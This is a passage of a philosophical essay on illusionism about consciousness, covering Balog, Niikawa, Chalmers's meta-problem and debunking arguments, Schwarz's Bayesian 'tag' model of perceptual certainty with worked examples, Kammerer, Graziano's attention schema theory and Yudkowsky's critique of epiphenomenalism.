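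Balog doubts that the definition is as neutral as it looks, because people understand it by introspecting. Someone who reads the list thinks of how a toothache hurts, not of a tendency to make judgments. Most readers may well take it this way, but that does not refute Frankish, because people can pick something out correctly and still be wrong about its nature. People who believed the sun was a god, for example, could still point to it.

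Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, goes further and argues that the whole dispute is fundamentally about words. He begins with the standard definition, on which a state is phenomenally conscious if there is some way the person feels in virtue of being in it. A headache feels like something, but a hair falling out does not. Niikawa thinks even illusionists would agree, in the ordinary sense of "feel". He then considers what philosophers sometimes add to the definition:

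- That the feeling seems different from anything physical or functional. Illusionists can accept this, because they try to explain why it seems so.
- That the feeling really is different from anything physical or functional. Illusionists deny that any such feeling exists, and Niikawa thinks their opponents should grant that one can reasonably doubt it.
- That the feeling is private, intrinsic or impossible to describe. Many realists doubt this too, so Niikawa thinks it does not belong in a definition.

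Niikawa concludes that illusionists define "phenomenal consciousness" as nonphysical and their opponents do not, so each side is right under its own definition.

This explains why the two sides often seem to talk past each other, but it does not fit what Frankish says. He denies that sensory states have felt qualities "whether physical or non-physical". If he were rejecting only nonphysical feelings, he would not disagree with Balog, but he does. Chandaria and colleagues also blur the difference between rejecting all felt qualities and rejecting only nonphysical ones. They report that, for illusionists, phenomenal consciousness does not exist, but then describe the illusion as belief in an extra, nonphysical layer. Ordinary materialists deny that layer too.

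On a stricter definition of experience, nearly everyone denies it. DeBrota and List point out that illusionists are unusual in openly calling consciousness an illusion, but they think most mainstream theories, including Chalmers's dualism, also deny something real because those theories leave no room for irreducibly first-personal facts. This is a reason to ask what a critic means by "experience" before accepting the charge that illusionists deny it.

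Under Schwitzgebel's definition, an illusionist can accept the first step of the starting-point argument. Everyone can be certain of having whatever toothaches and sights share, and their having it is consistent with materialism.

### Why a milder version leaves the hard problem standing

Strong illusionism is much harder to believe than weak illusionism, so it may be unclear why anyone would defend it. Chalmers thinks that illusionists who want to get rid of the hard problem have no choice. His argument is short:

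1. The hard problem arises as soon as someone grants that there is something it is like to be in pain.
2. Weak illusionists grant this.
3. So weak illusionists still face the hard problem.

The first premise is the most important. Someone can ask why brain activity hurts without believing that the hurting is private, intrinsic or nonphysical. A weak illusionist who shows that pain only seems nonphysical has defended materialism, but has not explained why the activity hurts. Chalmers himself accepts weak illusionism about the detail in visual experience, and it does not make the hard problem easier for him.

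A weak illusionist might say that "experience" just means whatever causes people's reports of experience, so explaining the reports would explain everything. Chalmers replies that this amounts to strong illusionism. The ordinary idea of how pain feels is not the idea of something that causes reports, because otherwise nobody would have found the hard problem puzzling. Someone who says that only the cause of the reports exists is therefore saying that nothing matches the ordinary idea.

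His argument seems right, but it does not undermine Balog's or Papineau's position, because they do not claim that calling some features of experience illusory makes the hard problem disappear. It counts against people who want the benefits of strong illusionism without denying that phenomenal consciousness exists. *no ghost in the machine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the strong view and treats consciousness as a subject for ordinary research, like the mechanisms of life.

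According to Chalmers, strong illusionists should say that nobody has ever felt pain. They may add that people's brains register damage and act to stop it. But they should not say that people feel pain "in a functional sense", because it seems obvious to everyone that pain hurts, and illusionists have to call that an illusion. Chalmers rejects their view mainly because he thinks it is too obvious that pain hurts for this to be false.

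### Balog's objections

Balog argues that illusionism is false and that anyone can see this by reflecting on their own mind. In the first person, the illusionist's claim is "I am aware of what appears to be q, but q doesn't exist", where q is an experience such as a pain. Someone who thinks this can pick out what appears to be q only by attending to it, and their thought contains what they are attending to. Balog reasons that q must therefore exist, since an experience and its appearance are the same thing.

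An illusionist will deny that the thought contains a feel. Frankish also doubts that containing one would help, since a thought that contained iron filings would not be about iron for that reason. Balog answers that illusionists then have to explain why a thought about pain seems to contain the pain, and why their doubts stop at experience. If people could be wrong about what they are feeling now, she asks why they could not be equally wrong about what they are thinking, in which case reasoning would break down. Her demand is reasonable, but it does not prove illusionism false, because her argument relies on the claim that an experience and its appearance cannot differ.

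Balog is more persuasive when she argues that illusionism is unnecessary. Illusionists can agree with dualists that zombies are possible because they are conceivable, but conclude that since materialism is true, experience does not exist. She points out that both sides assume whatever is conceivable is possible. She finds it far more plausible that this principle is wrong than that nobody has ever felt anything. Anyone who became an illusionist only to save materialism from the zombie argument should probably agree with her.

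Frankish also gives a reason that does not depend on that principle. He argues that when something resists physical explanation and shows up from only one point of view, the simplest explanation is usually that it is an illusion. He adds that realists such as Balog explain at most why people think experience could be nonphysical, not how it could be physical. His inference is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks they cannot be wrong about having experiences, and he acknowledges that it requires at least a remote possibility of error.

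Balog also thinks that believing in illusionism would be bad for people. She imagines Zombie-Mary, a brilliant scientist who has never felt anything. Zombie-Mary feels no horror or sadness when she sees a traffic accident, and Balog concludes that she cannot understand what is bad about pain. If illusionists are right, everyone is in Zombie-Mary's position. Balog cites a 2007 study in which people were more reluctant to harm creatures the more they believed those creatures could have experiences.

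Zombie-Mary is supposed to be a physical duplicate of an ordinary person, so she would turn pale, call an ambulance and have trouble sleeping afterward. Readers who picture her as indifferent are picturing someone whose brain works differently. The study examined what people believe about other creatures and did not test whether illusionists care less about suffering. Dennett compared such worries to the old fear that society would collapse if people stopped believing in immortal souls. Balog herself says that if illusionism were true, people would have to accept it whatever it did to their morals.

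Her hardest question for illusionists is how anyone got the idea of a feel if there has never been one. People built the idea of a unicorn from horses and horns, and came to believe in ghosts by misinterpreting things they saw and heard. But the idea of how pain feels does not seem to have parts, and it is supposed to be an idea of an appearance, so it is hard to see what people could have misinterpreted. If the idea refers to a real quality that nothing has ever had, it seems a miracle that people hit on it. If it refers to nothing, their thoughts about their own feelings are meaningless, which they don't appear to be.

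Frankish suggests that the idea does have parts. People may combine a general notion of a simple, private quality with an ability to recognize a particular state of their brain, much as a believer at a séance might point and say "that kind of ectoplasm". The believer is pointing at something, perhaps cheesecloth, but has a false theory of what it is. Balog says that Frankish is hand-waving about how such ideas get their content. Frankish accepts the description, but says that his account at least points toward a research program. To carry out that program, illusionists need to explain in detail how a brain without experience could become certain that it has some.

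## How a physical system could become certain of its experience

Almost everyone, not just strong illusionists, has to explain why people are so sure of their experience. When someone says "I am certain that I am in pain", brain activity drives the nerves that move their lips and tongue. Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, compares this with someone saying that there is a red apple in front of them. Light from the apple reaches the eyes, the visual system builds a representation, other areas use it in thought, and speech areas turn the thought into words. If the person adds that they are having an experience of the apple, their brain must also contain the information that they are having one, or it could not produce the sentence. Graziano, a neuroscientist, complains that most theories explain at best how neurons produce a feeling, but not how the feeling then affects neurons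 so that the person can report it.

Chalmers named the meta-problem in 2018. He wanted a physical or functional explanation of why people find consciousness puzzling, so he treated their intuitions about it as dispositions to make certain judgments and say certain things, which makes the meta-problem one of the easy problems. These intuitions include the beliefs that experience is not physical and that Mary cannot know what red looks like until she leaves her room.

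One of these intuitions explains much of the starting-point argument's appeal. Kammerer (2021), in *Certainty and Our Sense of Acquaintance with Experiences*, follows Chalmers in calling it the sense of acquaintance. People feel that their experiences are directly present to them, and that this presence shows them what the experiences are, with nothing hidden. Kammerer thinks the first feeling is why people find strong illusionism absurd, and the second is why they resist ordinary materialism.

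### Learning from a glimpse

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reached a possible solution by way of a problem about learning. In *Imaginary Foundations* (Schwarz, 2018), he asks how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it sees something. He works within Bayesian theory, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities. Write Pr for the agent's old probabilities and Pr′ for its new ones. The standard rule, conditionalization, applies when the agent learns that some proposition E is true. For any proposition A:

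Pr′(A) = Pr(A | E) = Pr(A and E) / Pr(E)

The new probability of E itself is 1, so the agent must be certain of whatever it learns. But it is hard to find an E that a glance could make anyone certain of. Someone who looks out of the window and sees water running down the street cannot be certain that it is raining, because a film crew might be shooting a rain scene.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule that does without certainty. Suppose you glimpse a tablecloth in poor light and come away 60% confident that it is green and 40% confident that it is blue. Jeffrey's rule tells you how to adjust everything else. If E₁ to Eₙ are the possibilities that the glimpse bears on directly, and x₁ to xₙ are their new probabilities, then:

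Pr′(A) = Pr(A | E₁) × x₁ + … + Pr(A | Eₙ) × xₙ

Suppose you want to know whether this is the cloth your aunt gave you, and you had thought this 50% likely if the cloth was green and 10% likely if it was blue. If you now think the cloth is 60% likely to be green and 40% likely to be blue, your new probability that it is the one she gave you is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 34%.

The rule does not specify where the 0.6 and 0.4 come from. Rudolf Carnap raised this problem in letters to Jeffrey in 1957, and Schwarz reports that nobody has found a plausible answer since. The type of experience can't determine the numbers alone, because someone who knows that most of the tablecloths in the house are blue should respond to the same glimpse differently. Adding the agent's current beliefs about the world is not enough either. Suppose a first glimpse raises your confidence in green from 30% to 60%. A second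 glimpse from the same spot should hardly change it, since it only repeats the first, but an equally dim glimpse from another angle should change it more. To treat the two cases differently, you need a record of what kind of experience you had the first time. Jeffrey had hoped to avoid relying on infallible records of that kind.

### Schwarz's robot

Schwarz asks how to design a robot that looks for mushrooms. Its light sensors send signals to a database of probabilities, but a red cube in white light can cause the same signal as a white cube in red light, so the robot has to take into account what it already believes. Schwarz (2019), in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, describes an animal that has left a snakelike stick in the grass and comes back to check whether it is still there. If its eyes produce a signal that either a snake or the stick could have caused, it should conclude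 that the stick is there.

The design that Schwarz recommends adds something to the database:

1. The robot has probabilities for ordinary propositions about its surroundings, such as that there is a mushroom to the left.
2. The designer adds a tag for every signal the sensors can send. A tag can be a bare label such as "A" or "B", because the robot does not need to know anything about the electrical events in its sensors.
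3. The robot also has probabilities for combinations of tags and surroundings. It might expect tag A more strongly if the cloth is green than if it is blue.
4. When a signal arrives, the robot gives the matching tag a probability of 1.
5. It then conditionalizes on that tag.

Schwarz calls the tags imaginary propositions and calls ordinary propositions real, by analogy with imaginary and real numbers. Each possibility the robot considers is a pair (w, i), where w is a way the world might be and i is a tag. Since the robot can pair any tag with any world, a tag alone rules out nothing about the world. The robot learns about its surroundings only because it thinks some pairs are more likely than others.

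In Schwarz's tablecloth example, the robot initially assigns equal probability to red, green and blue. It then receives a signal whose tag it expected with probability 1/4 if the cloth was green and 1/8 if it was red or blue.

| Color | Probability before | Probability of the tag, given this color | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/8 | 1/24 | 1/4 |
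| Blue | 1/3 | 1/8 | 1/24 | 1/4 |

The products add up to 1/6, and dividing each by 1/6 gives the last column. If the robot looked again from the same spot, got the same tag, and treated it as fresh evidence, it would repeat the calculation and raise the probability of green to 2/3. But the robot can expect to get the same tag twice from the same spot, whatever the color. If it assigns this a 95% probability for all three colors, getting the same tag again doesn't change the probability of any color.

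Taken alone, the robot's beliefs about the cloth follow Jeffrey's rule with inputs of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The tags explain where those numbers come from but do not guarantee that they are sensible. A robot with strange enough starting probabilities could treat a red litmus strip as evidence that the strip is blue. As with the reports that Sellars discussed, the robot's most certain beliefs are of no use as evidence without other beliefs.

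Schwarz hypothesizes that human brains work roughly like this. They could not follow the design exactly, because an eye with a million receptors, each able to register ten kinds of light, could send 10 to the power of 1,000,000 different signals, and no brain could store a separate response to each. Schwarz therefore expects the brain to compress its input first, so that the tags stand for features such as colors and edges. Standard methods in artificial intelligence use variables of this kind, and models of perception in neuroscience are similar. These similarities make the hypothesis plausible, but they are not direct evidence that the human brain contains anything like tags that it is fully certain of.

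### Why the robot would sound like a dualist

If the robot learned to talk and described its own perceptions, it would be more certain of them than of anything in its surroundings, because after each signal one tag has a probability of 1 while the color of the cloth remains uncertain. Schwarz thinks people are in much the same position. As you read this, you can rule out that you are having the experience of skiing down a slope with an icy wind in your face, even if you can't rule out that you are dreaming.

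Schwarz's model does not imply that people could make discoveries about their brains just by having experiences, the consequence that led David Lewis to reject revelation. The tags for reading and skiing are incompatible, but neither contains any information about brains.

Even in a completely physical world, the robot would also seem to know its perceptions directly, since a signal makes it certain of a tag without any reasoning. It would think that these perceptions were only contingently connected with physical facts. If Mary lived in such a world and her brain used tags, she could know in her black-and-white room that she would be in a certain brain state tomorrow and still not know which tag would come with it. If someone later showed her a red chip without naming its color, she would be certain of the tag but unable to tell which brain state she was in. For the same reason, she could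 coherently suppose that all the physical facts were the same and the tag was missing, which is how people think of zombies.

Schwarz also explains why experience and function don't seem completely independent. People can conceive of a world in which looking at a flower feels the way burning one's fingers feels in this one, but such a world seems much stranger than one with different laws of physics. If experience and function were independent, it should not seem so strange. In Schwarz's model, perception is useful only if the agent starts out thinking it very unlikely that a given tag has an unusual cause, so the swapped world is conceivable but has almost no probability.

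### Whether "I feel pain" is true

Schwarz says that experiences appear to have special nonphysical properties and that this appearance is an illusion, but he does not conclude that nobody feels pain. He imagines a community of physical creatures whose brains use tags and who are disposed to utter a sentence, Q, when they burn their fingers. When Bob burns his fingers and says Q, Schwarz would say, if pressed, that Bob has spoken truly, because Bob is in just the state in which the rules of his language call for Q. If it is appropriate to assert a sentence, it is also appropriate to call it true. Schwarz thinks "I am feeling pain" works roughly like Q.

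Schwarz admits that "true" has a stricter sense, in which a sentence has to represent the world as being a certain way. On the account of meaning he prefers, Q states no physical fact, because a competent speaker could believe all the physical facts and still coherently deny Q. So Q is neither true nor false in this stricter sense. This separates Schwarz from strong illusionists, who think people's beliefs about how pain feels are false.

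*Modal Inertness and the Zombie Argument* (Haze, 2023) builds on this idea. A command such as "Shut the door!" does not describe anything, so adding it to a description of a possible world does not change the world described. If reports of experience do not describe anything either, a complete physical description with "and nobody is in pain" added still describes the same physical world. Haze can therefore grant that zombies are possible and deny that this refutes materialism. If a dualist answers that "pain" refers to a further fact in the world, Haze replies that people are certain only of the tag, so they can doubt the further fact.

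The drawback of Schwarz's account is that a report of pain does not, strictly speaking, describe the speaker's condition. This is harder to accept when the report is about someone else. If a doctor says that a patient is not in pain and the patient is, the doctor seems to have got a fact wrong. Schwarz could say that the doctor has asserted a sentence that the rules of the language forbid in that situation, but most people would think the rules forbid it because it is false.

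### High confidence without full certainty

Andy Clark, Karl Friston and Sam Wilkinson adapted Schwarz's idea in 2019. They describe the brain as a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the one below. In their account, redness and pain are conclusions the brain reaches at the middle levels, whereas Schwarz's tags are simply given. The brain reaches these conclusions with great confidence because hesitation would be dangerous, for example if an animal stopped to wonder whether a predator's red beak was really red.

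On this account, some creatures became puzzled about experience later, when they learned to hold such conclusions fixed and consider different explanations for them. What looks like a fountain of water might be a fountain of vodka, or a dream. People noticed that the look could stay the same while the explanation changed, so they came to think of the look as a thing in its own right and wondered what it was made of.

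In Clark, Friston and Wilkinson's account, too, the brain is only very nearly certain that it is seeing red, although the person reports being completely certain. They say that a probability of exactly 1 would prevent other levels from correcting the conclusion.

### Kammerer's objections

Kammerer doubts that people are completely certain of their beliefs about their own experience. A blindfolded student who expects a razor at his throat may mistake the touch of an icicle for pain, then admit his mistake a moment later. People can also learn that their visual field is less colorful than they thought. And strong illusionists deny having experiences, which would be surprising if everyone were completely certain of having them.

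Near certainty would allow for these cases, but Kammerer points out that people are nearly certain of many things. He is nearly certain that his name is François and that he has two hands, and he finds neither fact mysterious. He also doubts that the brain could be nearly certain while the person is fully certain. That would leave room for doubt in the visual system but not in the person, and the person is the one who becomes an illusionist.

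Kammerer's other objection is that even complete certainty would not explain the sense of acquaintance, the feeling that one has a special way of knowing something. People are certain that 1 + 1 = 2 without feeling that numbers are present to them as pains are. Kammerer imagines waking up completely convinced that there is intelligent life on Mars. He would have no idea how he knew, and he would not feel that the Martians were directly present to him.

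Some delusions come close to this in real life. People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced a relative. One patient said he would find his own story extremely hard to believe if he heard it from someone else. A patient with Cotard delusion, who believed she was dead, said she did not know how she had died but that it might have been the flu. Neither claimed any special insight into the supposed fact. Kammerer allows that such patients may not be fully certain, and that their illness may have damaged whatever normally links certainty with a sense of acquaintance, so these cases are only suggestive.

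### Schwarz's reply

In his 2023 blog post *Kammerer on acquaintance and certainty*, Schwarz replied that most of these mistakes concern how to classify an experience. Someone may know what gnocchi are made of and still be unsure whether they count as pasta. Similarly, the student may be certain of his tag but wrong to call it "pain". Schwarz adds that someone who looks at 14 pens and miscounts them as 15 can still rule out that they are having the experience of skiing.

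Schwarz concedes that people can be uncertain about some of their experience. They may be unable to rule out that they feel very slightly warmer than they do. A patient whose brain hemispheres are disconnected might not know, with one half of the brain, what the other half is experiencing. He says humans only approximate his ideal agent.

Schwarz says illusionists reject a theory about what experiences are, while a tag is not a theory. Kammerer answered in the comments that illusionists can define experience by pointing to examples, such as pain and seeing red, and deny exactly what introspection seems to find in those examples. Schwarz replied that his model makes people certain only of *something*, with no role or description attached.

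This preserves the certainty by leaving very little content to be certain of, as Chalmers and Duncan did with direct phenomenal concepts, so the starting-point argument has very little to use as a premise.

Schwarz agrees with Kammerer that certainty does not explain the sense of acquaintance by itself, but he thinks the way certainty arises helps to explain it. A stimulus makes the agent certain of something new, immediately and without reasoning. If the agent classifies its experiences by what it becomes certain of, each experience will seem to reveal itself completely. Kammerer objects that high confidence would explain this just as well. Schwarz replies that full certainty helps to explain why nothing about the experience seems hidden.

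Kammerer's Martian example may be too simple to test this proposal, because it involves one belief that never changes, while Schwarz's tags change from moment to moment with whatever is in front of the agent. Someone who was always certain of the current weather at a place on Mars, in great detail and without knowing how, might come to feel that they were seeing it, or might only have an endless series of hunches. It is hard to tell which, but if they would only have hunches, Schwarz's model leaves something out.

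### Why illusionism is hard even to imagine

Kammerer, an illusionist, thinks illusionists have neglected a puzzle about their own view. People can easily accept that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are the same length although one looks longer. They can also imagine, without believing it, that they have no hands and are hallucinating them. But most people cannot make sense of the idea of seeming to be in pain without being in pain. Kammerer (2019), in *The Illusion of Conscious Experience*, calls the task of explaining this difference the illusion meta-problem.

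His explanation is that people think about experience by means of an innate theory of mind, which works automatically and which they cannot revise. He states its core as four principles:

1. Things can appear to a person, and an appearance can be correct or incorrect.
2. A thing appears to a person because the person is affected inwardly in some way. These inward effects are experiences.
3. What appears is settled by resemblance. A red rose appears to someone when they are affected in the way that most closely resembles a red rose.
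4. An experience of a thing is the inward effect that makes that thing appear.

On this theory, Julie can hallucinate a red rose because she can be affected in the way that most resembles a rose when no rose is there. Now suppose it merely appears to Julie that she is experiencing a red rose. By the third principle, she must be affected in the way that most closely resembles that experience. But nothing resembles an experience more closely than the experience itself, so she must be having it. Anyone who thinks in these terms will therefore find it contradictory to say that an experience appears to exist but does not. The same reasoning implies that whenever Julie has an experience, it appears to her that she has it.

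According to Kammerer, nothing in the brain fits this theory. Illusionists can avoid the contradiction by using "appear" in a technical sense, but people keep using the innate concept, so illusionism still sounds absurd, even to those who accept it.

The derivation works, and it explains why the difficulty arises for experience and not for hands or lines. Kammerer offers it only as a possible explanation of the resistance, and he gives no experimental evidence that people have such a theory. His main support for the third principle is that philosophers since Aristotle have often held that perceptions resemble their objects. That is some evidence that the idea comes naturally, but philosophers are an unusual sample. The account could also be true if people do have experiences, because it describes only how they think about them.

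### An unconscious inference

Kammerer rejects theories that trace the sense of acquaintance to faulty reasoning, because people can usually correct faulty reasoning once someone points it out. Shabasson (2021), in *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, defends a theory of this kind in which the reasoning is unconscious. It depends on three hypotheses:

- Introspection gives people the result when their brain classifies a sensory state, but not the process that produced it.
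- People feel that these classifications cannot be wrong. Someone who doubts that a tomato is red can look again, but has no comparable way to check whether it *seems* red.
- Anyone who judges something to be so also believes, at least tacitly, that they have a justification for the judgment.

When Mary looks at a tomato, her brain classifies her visual state as the kind that red things cause. She takes this judgment to be infallible, so she assumes that something justifies it. Introspection does not reveal the neural activity that her brain used to make the judgment, so she infers, without noticing, that some other property is present and guarantees that she is right. When she looks at grass, she infers a different property. Each property seems to have no parts, so she can only suppose that she tells them apart by grasping each one whole. She comes to believe that she is directly acquainted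 with what seeing red is like, although there is no such property.

Shabasson suggests that the belief persists because the feeling of infallibility comes from a part of the brain that other beliefs cannot affect. People might learn from a brain scan that their introspection had failed and still feel that it couldn't fail. This is speculative, as he says, but it answers Kammerer's complaint. The last steps of the theory are weaker. People often assume that something justifies a belief without feeling that they are in contact with that justification. Someone who knows the capital of Peru may be sure that they learned it somewhere, without that assumption producing even a faint impression of a classroom. Shabasson needs to explain why an inferred justification should seem so vivid in the case of red.

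### A model of attention

In *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*, Graziano (2019) tries to explain people's certainty that they have experiences by how the brain controls attention. By attention he means the process in which the brain strengthens some signals and weakens others, so that the stronger ones have more effect on thought and action. He begins with the brain's simplified model of the body. You can say where your arm is with your eyes closed because your brain tracks its position, but the model includes nothing about muscle fibers. His attention schema theory is that the brain keeps a similar model of its own attention to help control it.

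Such a model of attention would leave out details about neurons and synapses, which are of no use for controlling it. It would describe attention as something inside the person that takes hold of objects, makes them vivid and allows the person to act on them. A brain that relied on this description when talking about itself would claim to have an inner awareness with no physical makeup. Graziano prefers to call awareness a caricature of attention rather than an illusion, because "illusion" suggests that nothing real lies behind it.

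Chalmers suggested that a general model of how the brain represents things might explain people's claims just as well. Graziano answers that people do not report being conscious of everything their brains represent. Their reports closely follow their attention, though in some conditions people can attend to something without being aware of it.

Experimenters have used those conditions to test the theory. In 2016 Taylor Webb, Hope Kean and Graziano briefly showed people a visual cue and used a second image to hide it from awareness on some trials. The cue attracted attention either way, but attention to it was less stable over time when people were unaware of it. In 2021 Andrew Wilterson and colleagues reported that people could learn to use a cue to direct their attention toward a target only if they were aware of the cue. We would expect both results if awareness helps the brain control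 attention. A supporter of Baars's global workspace theory might expect them too, since that theory also holds that information people are aware of is available for more purposes. Neither experiment tested whether a model of attention leads people to call experience nonphysical.

Kammerer questioned whether a model that leaves out the physical details of attention would make consciousness seem nonphysical. Leaving out those details is different from representing attention as having none, so it is unclear why people don't think of consciousness as something whose weight and texture they have yet to discover. Graziano replied that the model makes such properties seem irrelevant. A tap on the shoulder does not seem to have an unknown taste, because taste has no place in the brain's model of touch. This explains why it sounds odd to ask how much an experience weighs, but not why people conclude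 that experience is nonphysical. It sounds just as odd to ask how much a waltz weighs, yet people don't conclude that dancing is nonphysical. Graziano's theory may explain why people believe in an inner awareness better than it explains why they think science will never account for it.

### The wish to be understood

Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, argue that Clark, Friston and Wilkinson's account leaves out the role of other people. The three Google DeepMind researchers think humans evolved a drive to have others understand their inner states, and invented words and art partly to satisfy it. Apes can act on their own uncertainty, for instance by declining a difficult memory test, but they don't invent signals to tell others what a feeling is like.

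The drive can never fully succeed, because words carry too little information. Fernando and colleagues cite an estimate that the optic nerve carries about 10 million bits per second, while someone reading silently takes in about 190. The word "red" therefore leaves out nearly everything about seeing a particular red thing. Fernando and colleagues think people notice what is missing, keep trying to express it, and mistake their failure to do so for a gap in nature.

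This explains well why experiences seem impossible to describe, but less well why they seem nonphysical. No description captures every movement of the water in a waterfall either, but nobody thinks that waterfalls pose a hard problem. Fernando and colleagues could answer that people have no comparable urge to make others feel what it is to be a waterfall. That might explain why people are more bothered when they fail to describe experience, but not why the failure leads them to doubt materialism. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that their account of people's motives neither proves nor disproves that there is a real gap.

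### Machines that report experience

One way to test such theories would be to build a machine with the proposed mechanism and see whether it made the same claims as people. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris took a small step toward this in 2017 with a software agent based on a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from axioms. Given axioms about colors and experiences of color, the agent derived some of the claims that people find puzzling about consciousness. This shows that such claims can follow from a few simple assumptions, but Muehlhauser and Shlegeris chose the assumptions, so the result is weak evidence about why people make the claims. Language models talk about experience far more fluently, but they are a poor test because they learn from text in which people describe their feelings and argue about the hard problem, and developers then train them further in how to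 talk about themselves. A language model could therefore produce the same claims whether or not it had anything like Schwarz's tags or an attention schema. A better test would use a system that had one of these mechanisms and had never encountered human talk about experience. If that system insisted that it had something no physical description could capture, this would be stronger evidence for the theory behind the mechanism.

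## Whether explaining the conviction undermines it

If neuroscientists one day fully explain how a brain becomes sure that it has experiences, and they never have to mention experience to do so, it is unclear whether people should then be less sure of it. Learning where a belief came from is sometimes a good reason to drop it. A man convinced that his neighbors dislike him may change his mind when he finds out that his new medication makes people suspicious. He has learned that he would have been convinced either way, not that the neighbors like him.

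Philosophers who reason from the origin of a belief to the conclusion that it is unjustified are giving a debunking argument. Some have used such arguments against belief in God. In 2006 Richard Joyce argued that moral beliefs are unjustified because evolutionary pressures produced them. Chalmers believes that experience is real, but he sets out a debunking argument about it because he thinks illusionists have no better kind of argument:

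1. People's beliefs about experience have a correct explanation that is independent of experience.
2. If they have such an explanation, they are not justified.
3. So people's beliefs about experience are not justified.

Even if this works, it does not show that the beliefs are false. In *The Paradox of Phenomenal Judgement and the Case Against Illusionism*, Maung (2023) imagines a thirsty traveler in a desert who believes out of wishful thinking that there is water ahead, and happens to be right. Anyone who inferred from the belief's origin that there was no water would commit the genetic fallacy. Still, people usually stop believing in something once they have no reason to, and Chalmers agrees that illusionism would be a natural next step.

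### What "independent" means

One of Chalmers's three replies is that a solution to the meta-problem would explain only people's dispositions to judge and say certain things. On his account of direct phenomenal concepts, a belief about experience is more than a disposition because an experience is part of the belief. An explanation that left out experience would therefore not fully explain the belief.

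He also denies that a belief about experience needs the right kind of cause to be justified. He thinks people are acquainted with their experiences, and that having a red experience itself justifies the belief that one is having it. Maung defends this reply with an idea from the philosopher Brie Gertler. A house helps to cause the thought "that house looks old", but an experience is embedded in the thought "this experience is vivid", so it can support the thought without causing it.

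Both replies assume that people have experiences, so they will not persuade an illusionist.

Chalmers's third reply does not have this limitation, because it depends on an ambiguity in the word "independent". A neuroscientist could explain why someone believes there is a table in the room by describing activity in the visual system, and never mention the table. The same activity could occur in someone who was hallucinating. But if a table caused the activity, the belief is in good order. A physicist could explain the belief by describing particles, again without using the word "table", although some of those particles make up the table. Chalmers distinguishes four kinds of independence:

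| Kind of independence | What it means | Does it hold for beliefs about tables? |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | The explanation does not mention the thing | Yes |
| Modal | Everything in the explanation could occur without the thing | Yes, for the explanation in terms of the brain |
| Causal | The thing plays no causal part in the processes described | No |
| Constitutive | The thing neither makes up nor consists of anything in the explanation | No, for the explanation in terms of particles |

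A solution to the meta-problem guarantees only descriptive independence. Anyone who thinks zombies are possible must also accept modal independence. The table example shows that these two kinds of independence do not make a belief unjustified, so the second premise is plausible only if "independent" means something stronger, perhaps both causal and constitutive independence. The first premise would then need separate support.

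Materialists who accept that experience exists can therefore reject the first premise in the sense that matters. If pain is a brain process, a neuroscientist who traces the words "I am in pain" back to that process has traced them back to pain, even if the explanation never uses the word "pain". Realizationists, who hold that experience carries out the processes behind people's judgments, can give a similar answer. The argument most threatens epiphenomenalists, who believe that the brain produces experience but that experience has no effects.

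### The coincidence argument

A stopped clock that shows the right time is right by coincidence, since it would have shown the same time at any hour. Chalmers thinks a second argument for illusionism draws on a similar worry about people's intuitions that they have experiences of a certain kind:

1. These intuitions have an explanation that is independent of experience.
2. If they have such an explanation and are correct, it is a coincidence that they are correct.
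3. It is not a coincidence that they are correct.
4. So they are not correct.

The appeals to beliefs and to acquaintance do not help here, because the argument is about intuitions rather than justification. Chalmers can still say that "independent" is ambiguous. If experience helps cause the intuitions, they are no more a matter of luck than beliefs about tables. A dualist might also say that laws of nature link brain processes to experiences, and that these laws explain why the intuitions are correct.

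Chalmers admits that some appearance of luck remains. If the laws could have been different, the same brains could have made the same judgments with no experience at all, or with pleasure wherever people now feel pain. He thinks this gives realists a strong reason to tie experience as closely as they can to the processes that make people talk about it. Identity theorists tie them as closely as possible, since on their view the process could not have occurred without the pain. But they then have to explain why the process seems possible without the pain.

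### Yudkowsky and the zombie's philosophy papers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, made a blunter version of the coincidence argument against epiphenomenalism in 2008. When a philosopher types a sentence about the mystery of consciousness, one can trace the keystrokes back through muscles and nerves to the brain activity that first formed the sentence. If epiphenomenalism is true, experience is not one of the causes in this chain, and the philosopher's zombie twin types the same sentence for the same reasons.

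Yudkowsky concluded that the part of Chalmers that writes philosophy is "deranged". In his view, it produces papers about consciousness for no valid reason, and according to the theory in those papers, they "just happen to be perfectly right, by a separate and additional miracle". Descartes held that the soul moves the body, but epiphenomenalists say that consciousness has no physical effects. Yudkowsky compared them to someone who says that burning wood releases a special substance with no effects, and who then needs another explanation for why fire melts snow.

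Chalmers wrote in 1996 that having an experience justifies a belief about it, and that zombies lack this justification. Yudkowsky pointed out that a zombie would have written the same passage. The passage could still be true, since two people can write the same words and only one of them be justified. But if epiphenomenalism is true, being acquainted with an experience has never caused anyone to write or say anything about acquaintance.

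When Yudkowsky published this attack, Chalmers replied that it targets epiphenomenalism, and that thinking zombies are possible does not commit him to that view. A dualist can hold that experience acts on the brain, and a Russellian monist can hold that experience is the inner nature of whatever does the causing. On either view, something else in a zombie world would have to cause what experience causes in ours. Chalmers is right about this, though he later conceded that a weaker form of the criticism applies to most of these views too. Once scientists can explain the conviction without assuming that it is true, its truth still looks a little miraculous.

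Yudkowsky's argument is a strong reason to reject epiphenomenalism, but it doesn't particularly support strong illusionism. He thought the problem disappears for anyone who believes that experience has effects, either as something physical or as a soul that acts on the body, because experience would then help cause what people say about consciousness.

### "People sometimes feel pain"

In 1939 the English philosopher G. E. Moore tried to prove that there is a world outside the mind by holding up his hands. He thought he knew that he had hands, and that no skeptical argument could be more certain than this. Chalmers uses the same strategy against strong illusionism:

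1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If strong illusionism is true, nobody feels pain.
3. So strong illusionism is false.

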